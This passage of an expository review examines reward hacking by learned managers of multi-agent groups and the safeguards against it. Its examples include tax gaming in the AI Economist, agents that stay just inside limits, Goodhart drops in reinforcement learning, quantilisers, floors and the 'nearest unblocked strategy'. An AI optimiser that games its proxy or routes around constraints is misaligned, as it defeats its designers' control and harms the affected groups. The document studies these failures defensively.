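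In one well-known simulation, agents learned to exploit the taxes the manager set rather than the measure of welfare it maximised. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained the tax planner mentioned in earlier sections to maximise total income multiplied by equality. The four or ten workers in the simulation gathered and traded wood and stone and built houses, and more skilled builders earned more per house. Each game lasted ten tax years. The planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each year and shared the revenue equally among the workers at the end.

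High earners learned to shift work, and therefore income, between years so that more of their income was taxed at low rates. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than tax evasion, because the workers could not hide income. This gaming did not appear under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax.

A likely reason is that US rates rise with income, while the learned planner, in the setting that Zheng and colleagues examined most closely, taxed middle incomes most heavily. Two invented schedules show why this matters. The first taxes income between 40 and 160 coins at 60% and all other income at 10%. The second takes 10% of income up to 160 coins and 50% of anything above that. In both cases, a worker earns 320 coins over two years:

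| Income in the two years | Tax if middle incomes are taxed most | Tax if rates rise with income |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 | 152 | 32 |
| 40 and 280 | 92 | 80 |

Under the first schedule, varying income saves 60 coins. Under the second, it costs 48.

The workers' gaming cost the learned planner more revenue than it cost the other tax systems, but the planner still raised the most revenue. It also did best on its own objective. With four workers in an open landscape, it scored more than 12% higher than a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and with ten workers it scored 8.6% higher.

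The incomes were real and the planner's score recorded them correctly, so this is not a case of proxy failure. The score did leave out how hard people worked, which lowered the workers' own utility. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a weighted average of the workers' utilities, which accounts for that effort, and these planners beat the Saez formula too.

### Does staying near the limits raise welfare?

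A manager may also set limits and exclude agents that cross them, which gives agents a reason to stay just within them. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated such agents, which they call threshold dancers. The simulations did not include a learned manager, and the agents followed scripts. The rules could tax interactions, audit them at random or temporarily freeze an agent if its recent interactions looked too harmful.

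Aiersilan and Savitt give each interaction a probability p of being beneficial, and define toxicity as the average of 1 − p over all interactions that the agents accepted. A toxicity of 0.3 means that an expected 30% of accepted interactions are harmful. They compute p from a score that combines progress on the task, the need for rework, failed checks and the other party's engagement. Toxicity is therefore a proxy too, and they acknowledge that they have not calibrated it against human judgements. With their settings, toxicity cannot fall below about 0.12, even if every interaction gets a perfect score.

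Three of their seven scenarios gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| Scenario | Agents | Total welfare | Welfare per agent | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 5 | 181.38 | 36.3 | 0.300 |
| Strict rules | 7 | 108.50 | 15.5 | 0.300 |
| Threshold dancers | 8 | 354.80 | 44.4 | 0.353 |

The threshold dancers' scenario had the highest total welfare of the seven scenarios, but none of its runs met the success criteria, which include a limit on toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt also conclude that strict rules reduced welfare by 40.2% without making the group safer.

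The totals are not comparable, however. The groups differ in size, and the threshold dancers' lead over the group without rules shrinks from 96% to 22% when measured per agent. The groups also contain different kinds of agents, so even the smaller lead may not come from staying near a limit. It is also unclear how near the limit the dancers were, because the discussion puts their freeze threshold at a toxicity of about 0.35, but the list of settings gives 0.80.

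Welfare also appears to leave out harm to third parties in these three scenarios. In the group without rules and the group with threshold dancers, a beneficial interaction gives the pair 2 points, and a harmful one takes 1 point from the pair and 2 from others. At a toxicity of 0.300, the pair gains 1.1 points from an average interaction and others lose 0.6, for a net gain of 0.5. At 0.353, the pair gains 0.94 and others lose 0.71, for a net gain of about 0.24. Counting this harm, but not taxes or reputation points, would give totals of roughly 82 without rules and 89 with threshold dancers. The group with threshold dancers would then be worse off per agent, at about 11 points against 16.

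Another experiment shows how much this choice matters. Aiersilan and Savitt made both parties to each interaction bear a share of the harm to others, and raised that share in steps. Toxicity stayed at 0.315 throughout because the scripted agents did not react. Welfare fell from 262 when the parties bore none of the harm to 97 when each bore half, which counts the harm exactly once, and to −67.5 when each bore all of it, which counts it twice. The project's website, SWARM, reports a similar effect, in which groups with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest groups but lost this advantage once each party bore at least half of the harm.

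The comparison between strict rules and no rules has the same weaknesses. The group under strict rules included an extra opportunist and an agent that set out to cause harm, and its payoffs were different too. Keeping toxicity at 0.300 in a worse group could be a success. A fairer test changes one rule and leaves everything else alone, as Aiersilan and Savitt did with the freeze threshold, apparently in the strict scenario:

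| Toxicity at which the rules freeze an agent | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38.2 | 0.335 |
| 0.35 | 108.5 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 143.9 | 0.333 |
| 0.65 | 147.0 | 0.327 |
| 0.80 | 147.0 | 0.327 |

Loosening the threshold from 0.35 to 0.80 raised welfare by 35% and toxicity by 9%. A manager rewarded for total welfare would therefore choose one of the loosest thresholds, even though a stricter one made the group somewhat safer. The tightest threshold produced the lowest welfare and the highest toxicity, probably because honest agents have a toxicity of about 0.26 in these simulations, so the rule froze them too.

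None of this shows that agents would learn to stay near a limit, because Aiersilan and Savitt scripted that behaviour. Scripted agents also could not show the benefits of adapting. In companion simulations where agents could improve their work after a rejection, welfare recovered much of what it had lost when agents had to bear the harm they caused.

### Can a manager learn to anticipate the agents?

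A manager trained against agents that adapt can take some of their reactions into account before anyone uses it. In the tax simulation, the workers learned alongside the planner, so the planner was never rewarded for revenue that disappeared once they changed their behaviour. The Saez formula instead needs an estimate of how strongly income responds to tax. A standard estimate from the simulated workers' behaviour was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to interactions between workers. For example, when taxes on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less from selling them.

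Training the workers and the planner at once is difficult, so Zheng and colleagues first let the workers learn without taxes, then exposed them to random tax rates, and only gradually allowed the planner to optimise. If the planner started too early, it failed to improve, partly because workers who had not yet learned to work sensibly gave it misleading results. With the gradual approach, repeated runs in the same setting ended with similar tax schedules.

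Training could prepare the planner only for reactions that the simulation allowed. The simulated workers could move income between years but could not hide it, so the planner never encountered tax evasion. The workers also shared one neural network and differed only in their skills and circumstances, so real taxpayers may find strategies that no copy of that network would try. Assuming that everyone is selfish and calculating can also backfire, as it did in Koster and colleagues' voting experiment.

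Agents can also keep learning after training ends. If the manager's policy is fixed, they can study it indefinitely. A manager that keeps learning can respond, but it depends on data that the agents help produce, so false or filtered inputs do more harm.

A manager that predicts the agents more accurately becomes better at raising whatever its designers chose to reward, even if they chose a bad measure. In the threshold model, a manager rewarded with the sum of the agents' pushes could learn exactly how each agent responds to payments, and would then drive the group past the limit sooner.

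## Which safeguards help against which failure?

Limiting how hard a manager optimises can reduce the harm from a bad measure, but it cannot help a manager that was already too weak. Minimum standards, independent indicators and human checks address some of the remaining failures. Most of the evidence on limiting optimisation comes from single agents, while researchers have tried several of the other safeguards on managed groups.

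### Why the goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why training can first help and then harm. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later rounds counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Every reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction.

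If the directions of the measure and the goal are less than 90° apart, moving straight towards a higher measure also raises the goal. Eventually the path hits a face of the shape. Training then continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the measure, which may lower the goal.

Suppose that in each round a manager either links two cooperators, cuts a link between two defectors or does nothing. The measure gives 1 point for linking, 2 for cutting and 0 for doing nothing, but the goal gives 2, 1 and 0. Training starts with equal shares of the three actions and always takes the direction that raises the measure fastest:

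| | Linking | Cutting | Doing nothing | Measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Path hits a face** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| **End** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the manager replaces idle rounds with cutting, which raises both the measure and the goal. Once no idle rounds are left, it can raise the measure further only by replacing linking with cutting, and the goal falls back to its starting level.

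Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated problems, such as grids and random environments with up to 512 states. They made each measure by mixing the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so we can't infer from it how often a carefully chosen measure would fail.

### Stopping early, and what it costs

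Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Designers first have to supply θ, the largest angle they think possible between the measure and the goal. Training stops when

gain in the measure per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the gain per unit of distance falls by half when the path hits the face. The measure and the goal are 60° apart, and one half is less than sin 60° (about 0.87), so the rule stops training there, with the goal at 1.33. Designers could continue only if they were sure the angle was less than 30°.

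Stopping there could also be a mistake. Suppose the true goal gives 0 points for linking, 2 for cutting and 1 for doing nothing. This goal is also 60° from the measure, but it rises from 1 to 1.33 and then to 2. Designers who know only the angle can't tell which of the two goals they have. The rule protects them in the worse case, but in the better one they get a third less than they could have had.

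In the experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In about four in five experiments there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

To use the rule on a learned manager, designers would have to estimate the frequencies from sample games, because a group of 20 agents has far too many states to list. The theory also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each next state, which may not hold if the agents keep learning. If designers can measure the goal directly, for instance by counting cooperators, they can watch it during training and don't need an angle.

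### How capable is too capable?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines the same trade-off for a far more capable optimiser. Its baseline, V₀, is the best result designers could expect from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal. Such a policy achieves little, but it does little harm, because causing great harm requires competence. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which is at most V₀.

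A perfect optimiser can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy contains enough information about the goal. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The value v is roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probabilities are. If V† is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

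That would be easy to supply, so the argument depends on the real numbers being much larger. The paper's example is a program that maintains a company's software. Describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes of data, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices turn out to be impossible.

A limited optimiser can do better than the baseline, V₀. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law" and models the limit as a penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies. However little information the designers can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure beats V₀. The proof requires that some uninformed policies do better than others in the real environment. It does not show how much pressure is right for the designers' proxy or guarantee a large gain.

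The catastrophe result assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the program learns about its environment, and that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. An extended version allows clusters of outcomes with the same value, but the clusters must still be unrelated to one another. The second assumption fits poorly for a simulated group in which the goal is cooperation, because someone who prefers 15 cooperators to 14 will probably prefer 16 to 15. A designer can also write that goal in one line, as "count the cooperators". The result is more worrying for groups of people, who may want many things that nobody has listed.

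Another safeguard, which relaxes the first assumption, is to keep updating the proxy while the program runs. For example, before cutting many links, a manager could ask members about outcomes it is uncertain about. The paper proposes this as a way to reduce risk without giving up capability, but leaves open when it would work.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also penalise a manager for moving away from a policy they already consider safe. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one such method, which compares policies by how often they take each action in each state. The manager maximises its measured reward minus λ times its policy's distance from the safe one.

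Penalising a policy's distance from a safe policy works only if the harmful policies are much further away than the good ones. Suppose each policy's score is its measured reward minus λ times its distance. The safe policy has a reward of 10, a better policy has 14 at a distance of 2, and a policy that exploits the measure has 20 at a distance of 6. The better policy scores highest if λ is between 1.5 and 2. If the exploiting policy is only 3 away, no value of λ works, because λ would have to be below 2 for the better policy to beat the safe one and above 6 for it to beat the exploiting one.

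*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a workable λ in four small grid environments, with ten training runs in each, and in many cases found none. A similar problem could arise with links, since a harmful manager and a useful one might both cut links between defectors and differ only in when they stop.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser ranks options by the measure and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a distribution that its designers trust. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which announced it in *New paper* (2015).

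Suppose designers trust a set of 1,000 policies as a whole, but one of them is disastrous and happens to have the highest score. A maximiser would always choose it. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks at random from the top 100, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the disastrous one. A quantiliser makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as a random choice from the whole set would, so its expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of a random choice.

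Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. For a manager, it could consist of rules that people have already tried on real groups, but few exist so far.

The risk from quantilising also depends on whether the manager samples each link change separately or a whole policy once. If it samples each change separately and each choice has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rounds is 63%. Sampling a whole policy once avoids this accumulation.

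Manheim accepts that quantilisers can prevent accidental over-optimisation and stop a program from exploiting others. He objects that they don't protect the program from agents that exploit it, or from failures that arise when several agents interact. If an agent can inflate the scores of 100 policies that suit it so that they fill the top tenth, a random choice from that tenth always gives the agent what it wants. In his threshold model with four agents and a limit of 10, if each agent randomly picks a moderate push of 2 or 3, the sum exceeds the limit in 5 of the 16 possible cases.

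### Shorter horizons

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it restricts useful planning along with harmful planning. It also discusses limiting how far ahead a program plans. A program trained on short-term results has no incentive to set up an elaborate exploit whose reward comes later, and an overseer's approval can replace long-term results in training. This combination has prevented some multi-step exploits by language models. Karwowski and colleagues also found that short-sighted training made drops in true reward less severe.

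Giving a network manager a short horizon without such approval could be disastrous. A manager that looked only at the current round would cut every link it could under Chen and Heydari's payoffs and add every link it could under McKee and colleagues'. The person who approves each change would have to foresee these effects, and a learned manager is supposed to be better at that than a person.

### Floors, and how a bare chain satisfies them

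A floor is a minimum that the manager may not go below, however much its score would gain. Chen and Heydari used one when they required the network to stay connected. These are some networks of six defectors under their payoffs:

| Network | Links | Plain sum | Connected | Fewest links of any agent | Most steps between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | −90 | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Ring | 6 | −36 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
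| Two separate triangles | 6 | −36 | No | 2 | No path |
| Chain | 5 | −30 | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| No links | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | No path |

The connectivity rule excludes the highest-scoring network, which has no links, but the chain satisfies the rule with only five links. If one of the four agents in the middle leaves, the chain splits in two.

Requiring two links per agent instead would exclude the chain but allow two triangles with no contact between them. With both rules, the ring has the highest score. Each floor prevents one bad network, and the manager then moves to the highest-scoring network still allowed. Manheim calls this way around a constraint the "nearest unblocked strategy". Floors are still useful if the designers would accept the worst network that satisfies them.

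A floor on participation should guarantee each member enough to take part. In the shared-pool experiment by Koster and colleagues, a player counted as active in any round in which they received more than nothing. But players could only return whole units, so anyone who received less than one unit had to keep it. A manager required to keep all four players active could have given half a unit per round to any player it would otherwise have cut off, and that player would have counted as active without being able to contribute.

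A floor on cooperation is harder to enforce because the agents, not the manager, decide whether to cooperate. If no policy available to the manager can keep ten agents cooperating, requiring ten will not produce them. Designers could make the manager hand over control to a fallback when cooperation falls too low, but they would need a good one. Freezing the links would be a poor choice, since cooperation declined in McKee and colleagues' static networks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* mentions training methods that include fairness or safety requirements as constraints, though its own manager used none of them.

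### Indicators that the manager never sees

Designers can also record what they care about and leave it out of the reward. Chen and Heydari's final network of 20 defectors is chain-like but has a few branches and about 20 links, one more than a true chain. Compared with the random start, four such indicators would show the following under the published payoffs:

| | Random start | Chain-like network of defectors | Apparent change |
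|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (the score) | −357.5 | −120 | Better |
| Cooperation rate | 50% | 0% | Worse |
| Links per agent | 9.5 | 2 | Worse |
| Members with at least one link | 20 | 20 | None |
| Payoff of the worst-off agent | Below −22 | −9, at a branch with three links | Better |

Of the four indicators, only the cooperation rate and the number of links would reveal the problem. The worst-off payoff would even suggest that things were improving, because it is calculated from the same payoffs as the score. An indicator is most useful if it can go wrong for different reasons than the reward. The total should stay among the indicators too, because Nguyen and colleagues warn that an intervention can look good on cooperation and cost while lowering welfare.

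Koster and colleagues rewarded their manager only for total earnings, but they also tracked the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. The manager kept more players active than equal or proportional sharing did, but not more than the rule that mixed the two. They could not have learned this from its higher earnings alone.

An indicator becomes less informative once the manager is rewarded for it. Dense networks and high cooperation went together in the groups under McKee and colleagues' trained manager. But cooperation fell steeply under their manager that maximised the number of links, and the number of links in those groups showed only how well the manager was adding them.

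Choosing between trained managers by their scores on an indicator is also a way of optimising that indicator. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies of their manager and picked one that performed well. If designers picked the copy with the best score on one indicator, part of its lead would probably be luck. They could get a fairer estimate of its performance by testing it on new groups or on an indicator not used in the choice.

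### The right to refuse

Players in McKee and colleagues' experiment could reject the manager's recommendations. The simulated players used in training could also reject them, with probabilities based on how people had behaved in earlier groups. The manager therefore had to learn a policy that would work even if some people said no.

The experiment cannot show how much the right to refuse changes helped, because no group had to accept them. In principle, this right protects whatever members value, including things the designers forgot to measure. Someone who values a friendship can keep the link even if cutting it would raise the score. The refusal rate is then a useful indicator, as long as the manager isn't rewarded for getting its recommendations accepted.

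A veto does not help if members' own interests lead them to agree. Under Chen and Heydari's payoffs, an agent that cares only about its payoff never loses by accepting a cut. Losing a link to a defector saves a defector 3 points and a cooperator 4, so even members with a veto would let the network shrink to a chain. Members can also use the veto against the group, for instance when a defector refuses to cut its link to a cooperator it exploits.

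McKee and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of dealing with the manager, and argue that the communities affected should have a say in how such systems are run. Human oversight has limits, though. Manheim points out that many systems already act too fast for people to supervise, and that supervisors are no better at spotting exploitation than people in general.

### Replacing the manager with a rule that people can read

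Researchers have also used distillation, which here means studying what a trained manager does and writing a simpler rule that behaves similarly. For example, McKee and colleagues' encouragement rule worked about as well as the manager it imitated.

Koster and colleagues chose their simple rule for the shared pool by testing 101 versions on simulated players and keeping the one with the highest total earnings. The versions ranged from sharing almost equally at any pool size to doing so only when the pool was nearly full. People found the chosen rule easier to understand than the trained manager. But because the researchers selected it by total earnings, it could have inherited any flaw in that measure.

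A rule that people can read may still fail outside the conditions in which it was derived. Qin, Zou and Wang needed two attempts to find a rule that worked on all four of their network types. The first version used only the wealth of the pool's members. It closely matched the manager on networks where everyone had the same number of links, but did badly on the other three types. The second version also used the number of links held by the agent at the centre of the pool.

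Reading a rule can reveal a problem before anyone uses it. If someone distilled Chen and Heydari's manager at an imitation probability of 1, the rule might be "cut links between defectors unless this would disconnect the network". A reader who asked what happens once everyone defects would see that the rule keeps cutting links until only a tree or chain is left. This would be much harder to find by inspecting a neural network's weights.

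A readable rule is also easier to exploit. Under Koster and colleagues' rule, a player who returns nothing still gets a quarter of the pool when it is full. Players knew that a large pool meant generous shares for everyone, but their groups did not earn noticeably less than groups under the trained manager.

Koster and colleagues also tested whether people would undermine a manager as they gained experience with it. They had 80 new groups play three games in a row, with either the retrained manager or proportional sharing. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the manager and fell under proportional sharing. This is encouraging, but the games lasted only about 80 rounds in total, and people who deal with a manager for years would have much more time to find its weaknesses.

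### Matching safeguards to failures

Most of these safeguards address proxy failure. Control failure requires a stronger lever, and training failure requires better training, such as training with the teachers that Qin, Zou and Wang used. In the table, "managed groups" means that researchers tried the safeguard on a group run by a manager or a fixed rule, but did not necessarily isolate its effect.

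| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping by angle | Proxy | Lost reward; a wrong estimate of the angle | Single agents only |
| Staying near a safe policy | Proxy | Exploits that are close to good policies | Single agents only |
| Quantilisers | Proxy, if harmful options are rare | Exploitative agents; harm from interactions | Single agents only |
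| Short horizon with approval | Proxy, if the exploit takes several steps | Effects that the overseer cannot foresee | Single agents only |
| Connectivity rule | Proxy, for complete loss of contact | Bare chains | Managed groups (simulated) |
| Floors on links or participation | Proxy | Networks or token offers that barely comply | Neither |
| Indicators outside the reward | Detects proxy failure | Someone still has to act on the warning | Managed groups (people and simulated) |
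| Right to refuse | Proxy, if members value what the measure omits | Changes that suit each member but harm the group | Managed groups (people) |
| Distilled rules | Training; makes proxy failure easier to see | Flaws in the original reward; new conditions | Managed groups (people and simulated) |
| Teachers during training | Training | A bad measure | Managed groups (simulated) |
| More authority | Control | More power to exploit a bad measure | Managed groups (simulated), but only by varying how often agents imitate |
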